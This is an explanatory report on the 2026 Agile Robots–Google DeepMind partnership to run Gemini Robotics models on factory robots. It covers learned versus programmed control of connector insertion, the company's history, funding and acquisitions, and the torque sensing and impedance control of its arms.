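# The Agile Robots and Google DeepMind partnership to put Gemini Robotics models into factory robots

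## What the partnership is and how factory robots are controlled

On 24 March 2026, Agile Robots SE, a robot maker in Munich, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a partnership on industrial robots. They plan to run Gemini Robotics, DeepMind's family of robot models, on Agile Robots' machines, beginning with factory work. Under this "strategic research partnership" (Agile Robots, 2026), the two teams plan to train, deploy and test robots together, with data from working robots used to improve the models.

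Most factory robots repeat movements that a person has programmed into them. Gemini Robotics uses a newer approach, in which a neural network computes the movements from camera images as the robot works. Suppose, for example, that a robot arm beside a line of car doors has to take a cable from a holder and push the plug at its end into a socket on the door.

### An arm that repeats stored positions

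OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists four main components of an industrial robot system in its technical manual: the arm, a controller (the computer that drives the arm's motors), a teach pendant (a portable device a person uses to steer the arm during set-up) and an end effector (the hand, gripper or tool at the end of the arm). In the connector job, the end effector is a two-fingered gripper that closes around the plug.

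To set up the job, a trained worker switches the robot to manual mode, which keeps its speed below 250 millimetres per second, and uses the pendant to move the gripper to the plug. The worker stores that position, moves the arm to a point in front of the socket, stores that position, and continues until the whole path is in memory. The finished program is little more than a list of commands: go to the first position, close the gripper, lift, go to the next position, push forward a set distance, open the gripper, withdraw. A signal from the conveyor starts each run, and every run takes the same time.

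This works very well for a job that never changes, because a good arm returns to a stored position very precisely, shift after shift. Robot makers call this property repeatability. But repeatability doesn't ensure that the socket is where it was yesterday. According to OSHA's manual, the robot's movement is predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. Factories use holders, clamps and conveyor stops to keep them constant.

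### When the socket moves or the plug changes

If a door arrives with its socket two centimetres to the left, the arm still goes to the stored point and presses the plug against the rim of the socket or bare metal. If the programmer set a force limit, the arm stops and someone has to clear the fault. Otherwise, the pins may bend.

Engineers have long had ways to deal with this. A camera can measure where the socket is, and the controller can shift the stored positions to match. This often doesn't bring the plug close enough. *SI-Diff* (2026), a paper on robotic insertion, puts the accuracy of camera guidance in cost-conscious plants at about a millimetre, but the industrial connectors in *SHaRe-RL* (2025) leave only 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of play. For the final alignment, the programmer therefore adds a search routine in which the arm presses lightly and moves in a spiral or a series of short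 steps until the plug drops in.

Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, a study from the Fraunhofer manufacturing institute in Stuttgart, that such search routines usually cover only about two millimetres and that experts have to tune them by trial and error. An earlier scripted search from the same group, which added a wiggling motion to reduce friction, succeeded in 76.7% of attempts. So a conventional robot can cope with the displaced socket, provided someone has installed a camera, written the correction and tuned the search for that particular plug.

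Much of this work has to be redone for a new variant of the plug. Its housing has a different shape, so the gripper may need new fingers. The Stuttgart group printed theirs to fit the connector, because some carmakers forbid gripping the cable for fear of damaging the wires. The grip position, pushing distance, force limit and search pattern also change. A worker has to take the robot out of production, teach it the new positions, and watch the program run at full speed before returning it. The worker also needs training on that make of robot, because manufacturers often use their own programming languages.

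*Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) compares the pendant with two less laborious methods. In hand-guiding, a person moves the arm through the path by hand, which requires no programming skill but still interrupts production. In offline programming, an engineer derives the path from design files without taking up the robot's working time, but someone must still adapt the path whenever the part differs. Collaborative robots, which are built to work near people, have simpler programming screens. But minor changes to a product or process still require significant manual adjustment, according to *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (Kavousian, Tesic and colleagues, 2026).

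How often a variant arrives depends on the factory, but the car industry has many of them. According to a Volkswagen manager cited in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026*, one existing connector system has more than 1,000 variants, which can combine into about 200,000 configurations.

### A model that turns images into movement

Learned control replaces the list of positions with a neural network trained on examples. Many times a second, the network takes in the latest camera images and sensor readings and outputs the next small movement. If the socket sits two centimetres to the left, the images change and so does the movement, without anyone having written a rule for the offset.

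Kernbach and colleagues tried this on the very job described here. A person steered the robot with a 3D mouse and plugged the connector into a car door, over and over, from different starting points. Steering a robot directly in this way is teleoperation. Each recorded run is a demonstration: in this case the camera images and the forces at the gripper, twenty times a second, from first approach to insertion. The researchers then trained a network to imitate the person. In its simplest form, training looks for the network settings θ that make the sum

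Σ ‖ f_θ(o_t) − w_{t+1} ‖²

as small as possible over all moments of all demonstrations. Here o_t stands for the recent images and force readings up to moment t, w_{t+1} for the forces and torques recorded at the next moment, and f_θ(o_t) for the network's prediction of them. On the real robot, an ordinary force controller turned each prediction into motion.

The group recorded 300 demonstrations in 68 minutes, with starting positions spread over a range of 20 millimetres, about half the width of the plug. The trained network inserted the plug in all 90 test attempts. Across five types of connector, the average success rate was 92.8%. In most failures, the plug caught on an edge of the socket and the arm stayed there. A known weakness of imitation may contribute to these failures. Small errors add up until the robot is in a situation that no demonstration covers, and it may not recover from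 there.

The tests were also easier than factory work. The camera and lighting stayed fixed, the gripper already held the plug, and an insertion counted as successful before the pins made electrical contact. Kernbach and colleagues consider the success rate too low for industry, which needs rates close to 100%. The network could handle a displaced socket, but each new connector variant needed its own demonstrations, which took about an hour to record.

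Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are an attempt to get past that second limit. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "push the grey plug into the upper socket", and outputs robot movements. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, counts VLAs among the "foundation models" of robotics, meaning models with a broad enough base that engineers can adapt them to new tasks and robots with little extra work. Developers commonly start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on demonstrations of many different tasks. A plug that the robot has never handled may still resemble things in that training material, so there is reason to hope that a new variant will need few or no new examples.

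Adapting such a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a given task or robot. For the connector, an engineer would record some demonstrations with the new plug and train the model further on those. The sets can be small. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) used 20 teleoperated demonstrations for each of five tasks, including putting a marker in a mug and pressing a red button. Those tasks tolerate errors of several millimetres, which would be too large for inserting a connector.

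The evidence on connectors is less encouraging so far. Kernbach and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a VLA completed 25% of USB insertions and 80% of electrical plug insertions. They also cite an early general model that learned from 130,000 demonstrations and completed 97% of attempts at tasks it had trained on and 76% at tasks it had not. Their own small network needed 300 demonstrations and performs one task. More general models seem to have been less precise up to now, and inserting connectors depends mostly on precision.

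An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, sensors and hands or grippers. An arm with a two-fingered gripper and an arm with a five-fingered hand can both insert a plug, but their motor commands have almost nothing in common, and a wrist camera records a different picture on each. Demonstrations from one body may therefore not be useful on another. Kube and colleagues compare each robot to a dialect that a single model might learn. Work that pooled demonstrations from many robots and institutions gives this idea some support. *HOST* (2026) notes that the resulting models outperformed ones trained on a single type of robot.

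An embodied reasoning (ER) model interprets a physical scene, plans the steps of a task and checks progress, while another system, either a VLA or a conventional program, moves the arm. In the car door example, the ER model might determine from the images that the cable has to pass behind a bracket before the plug goes in. It would then send the steps to the other system one at a time and request another attempt if the plug had not seated.

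Programmed and learned control can also share a task in other ways. In *SHaRe-RL*, the researchers scripted everything repeatable (the approach, the rough alignment and the steps after contact) and left only the uncertain insertion to learning. Factories have good reason to prefer this arrangement, since engineers can check scripted movements in advance. Kavousian and colleagues attribute industry's limited use of learned models to safety concerns and the unpredictable behaviour of AI. Kube and colleagues graded 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, with a language model doing much of the grading and experts checking it, and found that even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria.

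### Work that people still do by hand

Even so, conventional robots have kept spreading. Factories had a record 5 million in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. People still far outnumber them. Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, or roughly one robot to 37 people, according to the federation's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*. North America had 204 and Asia 131.

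The robots are also unevenly spread within a factory. In a car plant they dominate the body shop and the paint shop, where the parts are rigid and the work repeats. Final assembly in Western Europe is only 20 to 35% automated, depending on plant and product, according to the consultant Werner Geiger in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?* At BMW's new factory in Debrecen, Hungary, people do all the assembly work.

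One cause is variation, as petrol, hybrid and electric cars increasingly share a line and have different parts in different places. Another is money, which a smarter robot does not necessarily help with. Many Western plants already have more capacity than they need, and a breakdown at an automated station can hold up much of the line.

Cables are difficult for a more basic reason, which is that they change shape when anything touches them. A person adjusts without thinking, but a program of stored positions has no fixed shape to refer to. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?* describes a project by Nissan and the University of Tennessee in which a robot repeatedly put a 1.6-millimetre terminal into a 1.8-millimetre opening. The job became much harder as the connector filled up and the remaining wires had to fit into less space. Other soft parts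 cause similar trouble, and people still do most of the cabin assembly and wire harness installation, even in the most advanced plants.

Cramer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting cobots for sheet-metal SMEs with 3D object recognition and localisation*, report that small metalworking firms with short, fluctuating orders find standard automation too rigid and too costly. Kavousian and colleagues propose that setting up a robot should take significantly less time than doing the batch by hand. In the Stuttgart experiment, a person steering the robot needed about six seconds per insertion, so the 68 minutes of recording equal about 680 insertions. A worker using bare hands would probably be quicker and complete even more in that time. Learned control of that kind would therefore not be worthwhile for an order of 200 cables. If 20 demonstrations were enough, recording them at the same pace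 would take under five minutes, and learned control could be worthwhile for such an order.

An alternative is to redesign the product. Ingo Busche of Audi says that automation is no more than about 10% in large parts of wiring harness manufacturing and assembly. The Next2OEM research project reached around 90% in a demonstrator, mainly because its engineers designed the harness and the machines together, with connectors that a gripper can reach and wires that follow predictable routes.

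## How Agile Robots grew from a German research spin-off, 2018 to 2025

Zhaopeng Chen and Peter Meusel founded Agile Robots as a spin-off from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), where both had been robotics researchers. The company gives 2018 as its founding year, while *Agile Robots*, DLR's short profile of the spin-off, gives 2017. The company grew from ten employees at the start to more than 2,500 by the end of 2025. By then it had production in Germany, China and India and had bought several other automation companies.

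### From a robotic hand to Foxconn's factories

Chen studied engineering in China and joined DLR's robotics institute, where he earned a doctorate and worked on a humanoid hand. The investor-research firm Sacra traces the company's present hand to one that DLR developed with the Harbin Institute of Technology and described in 2008. Chen and Meusel's first business was also based on the robotic hand Chen had worked on. It was called Wessling Robotics, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive.

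At DLR, Chen also built robots for space stations and planetary missions. In *Founder Spotlight*, an interview on the website of Agile Robots investor HSG, he recalls asking himself when such technology would change everyday life on Earth. He thought the robotics industry was still tiny compared with the car and smartphone industries because most robots lacked intelligence. DLR lists the spin-off's technologies as robot arms and hands, artificial intelligence, machine vision and force-torque sensors. These sensors measure how hard a robot is pushing and in which direction, so an arm fitted with them can detect when a plug touches the rim of a socket.

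The best-documented early customer is Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. Chen told HSG that a team from Germany lived on Foxconn's campus for a time and studied how people did jobs that the robots could not. He says the technology started to become a product only after that. Ji (2022), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that Agile Robots began supplying the world's largest smartphone maker in 2021. Ji doesn't name the customer, but it is probably Foxconn.

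Less information is available about Agile Robots' work in the car industry. *Agile Robots on an expansion course* (Wolfenstein, 2025), a marketing blog, names BMW in China as a customer but doesn't describe what the robots did there. Agile Robots also worked on medical robots, including a system that lets staff take throat swabs from a distance.

### The 2021 funding round and the links with China

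In September 2021 Vision Fund 2, a technology fund run by Japan's SoftBank Group, led a $220 million investment in Agile Robots, which was then worth about $1 billion. According to Euronews (2021), the financial investors included Abu Dhabi Royal Group, Hillhouse Ventures, Sequoia Capital China (now HSG) and Linear Capital. Three industrial investors also took part: the phone maker Xiaomi; Foxconn Industrial Internet, Foxconn's subsidiary in Shenzhen; and Midas, a firm founded by former Foxconn executives.

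Reuters at the time called Agile Robots a German-Chinese startup with headquarters in Munich and Beijing, in a report that PE Insights reprinted. A SoftBank manager presented the investment as support for "the growing European and Chinese technology sector".

The "China worries" in The Information's headline about the round concerned SoftBank's money rather than German technology. Chinese authorities had been cracking down on technology companies, and cybersecurity reviews had pushed down the shares of Didi and Full Truck Alliance, two of SoftBank's large investments. A startup with a head office in Beijing might have looked exposed to the same risk.

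The worry about Chinese control arose in 2023, when Agile Robots bid for the insolvent Munich robot maker Franka Emika. Feigl (2023), in *Agile Robots acquires Franka Emika*, summarises reporting by Business Insider that five of Agile Robots' seven board members were entrepreneurs and investment managers from Shanghai and Beijing. The Munich entrepreneurs Christoph and Martin Schoeller warned the economics ministry against the sale in a letter that described Agile Robots as "controlled by entities and institutions based in China". The Schoellers had a reason to make the warning sound serious, because they wanted to buy Franka themselves, but their motives have no bearing on the makeup of the board.

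Table.Media's *Franka Emika* (2023) compared Franka's sale to Agile Robots with the earlier sale of Kuka, a much larger German robot maker, to the Chinese company Midea. It noted that the Franka sale could fall under German foreign trade law, although its headline called the matter a storm in a teacup. The sale went ahead, and Franka is now a subsidiary of Agile Robots.

Chen has denied that China controls the company. In 2025 he said that its roots are in Germany, that its largest investor is Japanese and that Chinese investors hold only a single-digit percentage. In 2023 the company said that SoftBank, Foxconn and the founders together held a majority. Neither statement included a separate figure for each of them.

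Public figures allow a rough check on who held the majority. If the company was worth $1 billion after the 2021 round, the $220 million bought about 22% of it, shared between SoftBank and at least seven other investors. Ji reports that Foxconn Industrial Internet invested another $30 million in 2022, which would be about 3% at a similar valuation. For SoftBank, Foxconn Industrial Internet and the founders to hold a majority in 2023, the founders must have owned at least a quarter of the company, unless SoftBank had bought more shares since 2021. The other shareholders, who included Temasek of Singapore and Chimera of Abu Dhabi as well as the Chinese funds, could have held almost half.

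So the Chinese stake could have been below 10% in 2025, but the 2021 and 2022 figures are not enough to establish that. Several Chinese funds had invested before SoftBank did. Later rounds may have diluted their shares, or they may have sold some. The total also depends on whether the company counts Foxconn Industrial Internet as Taiwanese or Chinese, though this probably changes it by only a few percentage points. A small shareholding can still bring influence, because investors can hold board seats out of proportion to their shares.

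The Munich side of the company has become more prominent since then. By November 2023 Agile Robots described itself as headquartered in Munich and did not mention a second head office. In 2025 it opened a new global headquarters there, with Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, in attendance. About 2,300 people then worked for the company, 900 of them in Germany. Wolfenstein lists three German sites, two in India and seven in China: Beijing, Changsha, Chongqing, Harbin, Kunshan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou. The company is registered and headquartered in Germany, but its largest investor is a Japanese firm and a large part of its operations is in China. In November 2026 Nvidia, Hitachi and T.Capital joined SoftBank in a further funding round.

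The total the company had raised by the end of 2025 is less clear. Ji counts six rounds worth about $308 million up to April 2022, and Sacra's highest estimate of the disclosed total is $380 million. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*, gives total funding of around $2 billion. Subtracting that round's $500 million leaves about $1.5 billion, over $1 billion more than the disclosed rounds.

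Telecompaper's *Agile Robots raises USD 500 million in SoftBank-led funding round* labels the 2026 investment Series F. The 2021 round was Series C, so rounds D and E presumably came in between. Sacra, writing in mid-2026, knew of no disclosed round after April 2022. The company may have raised the money without publicity, or its total may include loans. Outsiders cannot tell from the announced rounds who has put the most money into the company.

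### What each purchase added

Agile Robots has grown partly by buying other companies, beginning with two deals in the autumn of 2023.

The first was for idealworks, which BMW founded in late 2020 to sell a transport robot it had developed for its own plants. BMW Group describes the robot as a flat vehicle that finds its own way through a factory and carries up to a ton. In the BMW press release *idealworks*, Ullrich announced Agile Robots as the majority shareholder, and Agile Robots bought the remaining shares in September 2025. It gained the robot, now called the iw.hub, along with software for managing fleets of these robots and a close relationship with a large carmaker.

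Agile Robots next took over Franka Emika, now called Franka Robotics, and its roughly 100 employees. Franka had filed for insolvency in August 2023 after failing to secure new financing, even though its order books were reportedly full. According to Automation Expo's *Franka Emika robotics company sold to competitor Agile Robots*, the losing bidders were the Schoellers' investment company and Neura Robotics, another German robot maker. Agile Robots did not disclose the price, but Business Insider put it at €33 million.

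Handelsblatt reported that Franka had sold the rights to about 700 patents weeks before filing for insolvency. The insolvency administrator was trying to undo the sale, and shareholders had obtained preliminary injunctions against it. These efforts were unresolved when Agile Robots bought Franka, so it was unclear how much of Franka's intellectual property the purchase included.

Franka is probably the most relevant purchase for the work with DeepMind, because many university laboratories use its arms to study robot learning. Researchers used the arms to record much of DROID, a large public collection of demonstrations, and the arms also appear in Open X-Embodiment, which combines data from many types of robot. Sacra rightly argues that Agile Robots therefore owns the hardware on which much of the next generation of robot AI is being developed. The purchase gave Agile Robots a robot that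 many researchers already know how to use, but no special claim to the data. The universities published the recordings they made, so competitors can train on them too.

Agile Robots had also made two smaller acquisitions, BÄR Automation and audEERING, by mid-2025. Sacra describes BÄR as a builder of special-purpose machinery for the car industry. audEERING is an AI company whose technology lets people talk to machines. A company profile from the trade fair Hannover Messe lists both as subsidiaries, along with Franka and idealworks.

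The largest purchase by headcount was thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering, which builds production systems for carmakers. Agile Robots (2025) announced the deal in November 2025 and completed it on 1 April 2026, a week after announcing the partnership with DeepMind. The price is undisclosed. The business began in Bremen in 1950 as Johann A. Krause and now operates as Krause Automation. It brought about 650 employees and ten sites in Europe and North America. Its 2024 revenue was "in the hundreds of millions", so it may have been as large as Agile Robots' revenue.

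Krause gives Agile Robots experience in designing whole production lines and access to the carmakers that run them. Krause's engineers do the kind of work the connector job needs, such as deciding where the arm stands, how the doors arrive and what happens when an insertion fails. But Agile Robots is entering the business at a difficult time, because the company describes the car industry as undergoing profound change.

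### Revenue, research spending and losses

Agile Robots reports revenue of around €200 million for 2024 and says its revenue has doubled every year since it was founded. That growth claim is hard to check and probably only roughly true. It would imply revenue of about €12 million in 2020 and €100 million in 2023. Some of the increase in 2024 must also have come from adding the revenue of companies it had just bought, though Agile Robots has not said how much. Sacra estimates that growth slowed to 51% in 2025, which would put revenue at about €300 million.

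The available figures for anything beyond revenue come from investor-research sites, and they conflict. Sacra cites audited 2024 accounts showing revenue of €199 million, a gross margin of about 32% and research and development spending of about €83 million. Craft's company profile, *Agile Robots*, lists revenue of €103.4 million for the same year, with a gross profit of €17.3 million and a net profit of €13.1 million.

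Craft's figures may differ from Sacra's because they cover only the parent company, while Sacra's cover the whole group. German groups often file both sets of accounts. Sacra's revenue figure matches the company's own. The gross profit of €17.3 million listed by Craft would also be far too small to pay for a research department of the size Agile Robots reports, so Craft's figures are unlikely to cover the whole group.

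Neither site gives a loss figure for the group, but Sacra's numbers suggest it lost money. A 32% margin on €199 million leaves about €64 million before any sales or administrative costs, which is €19 million less than the research spending. The loss in the accounts could be smaller if the company spreads part of its research cost over several years as an investment, or if it earns interest on its cash. Sacra also reports that the company expects to become profitable in 2028 or 2029, which implies that it isn't profitable yet.

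High research spending is to be expected from a company that develops its own robots and AI models. In November 2025 Agile Robots reported more than 1,000 AI and robotics experts among its 2,500 employees. By April 2026 it reported more than 1,500 research and development specialists among 3,200. About 650 of the roughly 700 additional employees came with Krause. Unless the earlier figures were very loosely rounded, most of the additional researchers must therefore be Krause engineers, who normally design production lines for customers. The size of the research team may therefore be a poor guide to how many people work on learned control.

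### What "over 20,000" installed solutions could mean

Agile Robots says it has deployed "over 20,000 robotic solutions" worldwide. This number matters more than for an ordinary robot maker because the partnership with DeepMind depends on data from working robots. If all 20,000 were arms handling parts under a camera, Agile Robots would be an exceptionally valuable partner.

The company has not publicly defined "solution", which could mean a single arm, a vehicle, a workstation with several robots, or possibly a software installation. Sacra describes a "20,000-unit installed base" that generates industrial data, but the company's figure does not show that every solution is a robot or that every robot supplies data.

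If revenue did double every year to €200 million in 2024 and then reached €300 million in 2025, Agile Robots has taken in about €700 million since it was founded. Divided by 20,000 solutions, that is €35,000 each, roughly the price of one Franka research arm. Most of the solutions are therefore probably single machines rather than whole production lines. The average is only a rough guide because the count may include robots that Franka and idealworks sold before Agile Robots bought them.

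The speed of the increase is also odd. The company's figure was over 10,000 in June 2025, and Sacra dates the figure of 20,000 to late 2025. Sacra attributes the doubling partly to idealworks' vehicles at BMW, but Agile Robots (2025) put the number of these vehicles, called iw.hubs, at just over 850 that September. Even if the company had added all of them to its count in those six months, they would account for less than a tenth of the increase. It may also have counted some of them earlier, since it had already been the majority owner of idealworks for almost two years.

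Sales don't easily explain the increase either. Half of Sacra's estimated revenue for 2025 is €150 million, which would be €15,000 for each of 10,000 new solutions, including installation, and that seems too low for industrial arms. The June figure may have been out of date, or the company may have started to count more kinds of product.

On the available evidence, the transport robots are therefore a small part of the total, although 4% is a minimum because idealworks may have vehicles at other customers. They are also the least useful part for DeepMind, because an iw.hub moves goods but has no hand or gripper. Its records could help another vehicle avoid a forklift, but they contain no examples of grasping a cable or pushing a plug into a socket.

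Many of the arms may not be much better as a source of data. An arm that repeats a stored path ten thousand times produces nearly the same recording each time, which teaches a model little about how to handle a socket that has moved. Many arms may also lack a camera, which leaves no images to learn from. The most useful robots would be those with cameras and force sensors that do varied work, or that people steer by teleoperation. Foxconn's electronics assembly might include some of these.

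Manufacturing Dive asked Chen in April 2026 how customers were using the 20,000 solutions. He named the car industry, electronics, logistics and mechanical engineering, but gave no numbers for any of them. He said demand was strongest in industries with "highly standardized or recurring workflows", where a robot's recordings are likely to vary least.

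## The arms, hands and humanoid that the models are to control

Whether a robot can insert a plug when the socket has moved depends on the machine as well as the model. If the robot makes a wrong movement, an arm that can measure contact forces and give way to them may avoid bending the plug's pins, while a stiffer arm would bend them. Wessling and Demaitre (2026), in *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid*, list the machines in Agile Robots' range: the Diana 7 arm, Franka's FR3 arm, the Thor series of arms, the five-fingered Agile Hand and the humanoid Agile ONE. These machines differ considerably in how well they can sense contact.

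### The arms and their data sheets

Diana 7 is an arm for delicate assembly. Each of its seven joints has a sensor that measures torque, the turning force on the joint. Agile Robots' product flyer *Diana 7* (2026) lists the arm's force control as precise to 0.5 newtons, about the weight of a 50-gram object. Electronics factories in China have used it to fit components into smartphones, tablets and PCs, according to Agile Robots' *Diana 7 Brochure*.

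Each joint gives an arm one degree of freedom, meaning one independent way to move. Six are enough to bring a gripper to any position and angle within reach. With a seventh, the arm can also move its elbow while the gripper stays still, which helps it avoid obstacles such as the edge of a car door.

The FR3 (Franka Research 3) also has seven joints with torque sensors, but it is lighter and carries less. The Thor arms have six joints and are for heavier work, such as stacking boxes. Agile Robots' *Thor series* (2026) lists collision detection for all of them but joint torque sensors only for the Thor 7 Pro. Agile Robots' product page for the series, *Powerful versatility*, marks the Thor 3 as available only in the Asia-Pacific region and the Thor 20 as "coming soon".

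| Arm | Joints | Payload | Reach | Repeatability | Weight | Joint torque sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana 7 | 7 | 7 kg | 923 mm | ±0.05 mm | 28 kg | All joints |
| FR3 | 7 | 3 kg | 855 mm | Within ±0.1 mm | 18 kg | All joints |
| Thor 3 | 6 | 3 kg | 600 mm | ±0.03 mm | 14 kg | None listed |
| Thor 7 | 6 | 7 kg | 900 mm | ±0.03 mm | 32 kg | None listed |
| Thor 7 Pro | 6 | 7 kg | 900 mm | ±0.03 mm | 38 kg | Yes |
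| Thor 12 | 6 | 12 kg | 1,300 mm | ±0.05 mm | 35 kg | None listed |
| Thor 20 | 6 | 20 kg | 1,700 mm | ±0.1 mm | 72 kg | None listed |

Every arm in the table repeats positions precisely enough to plug in an industrial connector, so the main difficulty is still locating the socket. *The DLR Lightweight Robot* (Albu-Schäffer, Haddadin and colleagues, 2007) argued that a very accurate arm gains little from its accuracy if information about its surroundings is inaccurate.

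### How a joint measures torque

In each joint, a motor turns a gear that moves the next section of the arm. A controller can estimate the load on the joint from the motor's current, but friction in the gear distorts the estimate. A torque sensor on the far side of the gear avoids most of this error. In the DLR arm that Albu-Schäffer and colleagues describe, the sensor consists of strain gauges on a flexible part of the gear and has an error below 0.5%. A load twists that part slightly, which stretches the gauges and changes their electrical resistance.

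To detect contact, the controller calculates the torque that each joint needs to carry the arm's weight and produce its current movement. If the measured torque differs from this, something outside the arm is probably pushing on it. For example, a sideways push of 2 newtons on the gripper, half a metre from a joint's axis, can change that joint's reading by up to 1 newton-metre. The controller combines the readings from all the joints to estimate the force at the gripper. The joint sensors also register a collision at the elbow, which a single force sensor at the wrist would miss.

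### Impedance control

A conventional controller tries to reach the commanded position, and if something is in the way it pushes harder. Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected the gripper to its target. The force is stiffness times position error, minus damping times velocity:

F = K(x_d − x) − Dv

Here x_d is the target position, x is the gripper's actual position, v is its velocity, K is the stiffness of the virtual spring and D is the damping. The first term pulls the gripper towards the target, and the pull grows with distance. The second term resists movement, so the gripper settles instead of swinging back and forth.

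The controller repeats the following steps:

1. It reads the joint angles and calculates the gripper's position and velocity.
2. It puts the position error and the velocity into the formula to get a force.
3. It converts this force into a torque for each joint and adds the torque that holds up the arm's weight.
4. The electronics in each joint compare the required torque with the sensor's reading and adjust the motor.

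In the DLR arm, the central computer ran the first three steps 1,000 times a second, and the joints ran the fourth 3,000 times a second.

If a model misjudges the socket's position, the plug may hit the rim and stop the gripper 4 millimetres short of its target. The velocity is then zero, so only the spring term remains. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 0.004 × 500 = 2 newtons, about the weight of a 200-gram object. At 50,000 newtons per metre, the same error produces 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. A force of 2 newtons would probably do no harm, but 200 newtons could bend the pins or trip a force limit.

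Franka Robotics' *Franka Research 3* (2026) lists an adjustable stiffness of 10 to 3,000 newtons per metre, so 500 is an ordinary setting for an FR3. Even at the maximum, a 4-millimetre error would produce only 12 newtons of force. A stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre is outside this range and represents a stiff, position-controlled arm.

A soft arm has disadvantages too. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the arm sags by 4 millimetres if the gripper picks up a 200-gram tool whose weight nobody has entered in the controller. A force error of 0.5 newtons shifts the gripper by a millimetre, which is more than the play in the connector. Pushing is also awkward, because if a plug needs 20 newtons to snap into place, the target has to be 40 millimetres beyond the point of contact.

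Engineers can reduce these problems by choosing a different stiffness for each direction, for example firm along the plug's axis and soft sideways. Albu-Schäffer and colleagues stress that software can change these values for every step of a job.

### Why a slightly wrong model needs a compliant arm

A learned model will often be wrong by a millimetre or more, and it is much slower than the controller. In *USER* (2026), a system for training robots on real hardware, the learned model sent a Franka arm a new target ten times a second, while an impedance controller corrected the arm's motion toward that target 1,000 times a second, or about 100 times per target.

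Contact can occur at any point between two decisions. If the target is moving forward at 50 millimetres per second when the plug hits the rim, it can travel another 5 millimetres before the model reacts. This extra travel adds 2.5 newtons of force with the soft arm in the example and 250 newtons with the stiff one. Even a model with perfect judgement would have this problem, because its information is up to a tenth of a second old.

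A compliant arm also gives the model time to correct itself. While the plug rests lightly against the rim, the model receives new images and force readings and can, for example, move the plug a little further to the left. But compliance doesn't guarantee that the model will correct itself, as the stuck plugs in the Stuttgart experiment showed.

A factory can also soften contact by fitting a force sensor to the wrist of an ordinary industrial arm, but Albu-Schäffer and colleagues write that such a heavy, stiff arm must then move much more slowly to remain stable. Another option is a springy mount between the arm and the gripper. This works at high speed, but the softness is built into the hardware, and each type of part ideally needs its own mount.

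Many jobs need almost no compliance. Moving parts from a bin to a tray, for example, usually tolerates errors of a few millimetres. *USER* also used a cheaper arm with simple position control and no force or torque sensors. A Gemini model could therefore be useful on an ordinary Thor arm, but Diana 7, the FR3 and the Thor 7 Pro look much better suited to inserting connectors.

### DLR's light arms and hands

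This design comes from DLR, where Agile Robots' founders worked. DLR (2011) traces its light arms to its work on robots for space, which moved from large, rigid machines to light and compliant ones. DLR completed its first light arm in 1995 and presented the second in 2000 and the third, the LWR III, in 2003. The LWR III weighed 14 kilograms and could lift its own weight, according to DLR's *LWR III*. Industrial robots typically weigh at least ten times their payload.

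A light arm bends and vibrates more than a heavy one. DLR's engineers used the torque sensors partly to measure these vibrations so the motors could counteract them. The sensors also let the arm search for a hole by touch.

Factories have used this method for years without a learned model. DLR licensed the LWR III to Kuka in 2004, and from March 2009 a Mercedes-Benz plant in Untertürkheim used Kuka's version to assemble rear-axle gearboxes. By December 2012 the arms had assembled more than 500,000. This is stronger evidence that compliant arms work in industry than any laboratory test, although gearboxes are an easier job than cables because they are rigid and made in large numbers.

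Diana 7 has the same number of joints as the LWR III and almost the same reach, but it weighs twice as much and has half the payload. This comparison somewhat overstates the older arm's advantage, because the LWR III could carry its full load only at low speed. Franka's arms also have a DLR background, as Sami Haddadin, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, later co-founded Franka Emika.

At DLR, Chen worked on the same kind of control for fingers. In *Experimental Study on Impedance Control for the Five-Finger Dexterous Robot Hand* (2010), Chen, Lii and colleagues tested it on the hand that DLR and Harbin had developed. They commanded a finger to move to a position behind a rigid object. The joints followed the planned path closely until the finger touched the object, and then the torque rose steadily with no sign of instability. Two of the joints had a stiffness of 0.0625 newton-metres per degree,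 so stopping one of them 10 degrees short of its target would produce about 0.6 newton-metres of torque.

Agile Robots' *Agile Hand* describes the current product, which weighs 1.5 kilograms and has torque and position sensors in every motor-driven joint. Touch sensors are optional. The hand's 21 joints provide only 16 degrees of freedom because one joint in each finger moves together with another. The hand would use up half the payload of an FR3, while a Diana 7 carrying it could still lift 5.5 kilograms.

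Each fingertip can press with 10 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, a thumb and one finger pressing from opposite sides can hold a plug against a push of about 10 newtons before it slips. A plug that needs 20 newtons would require more fingers or support from behind. A simple gripper with fingers shaped to fit the connector may do this job better, but the hand can also pick up a screw or use a tool without a change of gripper.

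### Why robot-learning laboratories use Franka arms

Researchers who train robot models need to send their own commands to the motors and record the sensor readings. In 2020 many commercial arms made this difficult. *A Modular Robotic Arm Control Stack for Research* (2020) notes that the standard research software from Universal Robots, a large maker of collaborative arms, accepted position and velocity commands but gave no access to the UR5e arm's force control mode. Franka's interface accepted torque commands 1,000 times a second. The paper's software made it easy to switch between controllers.

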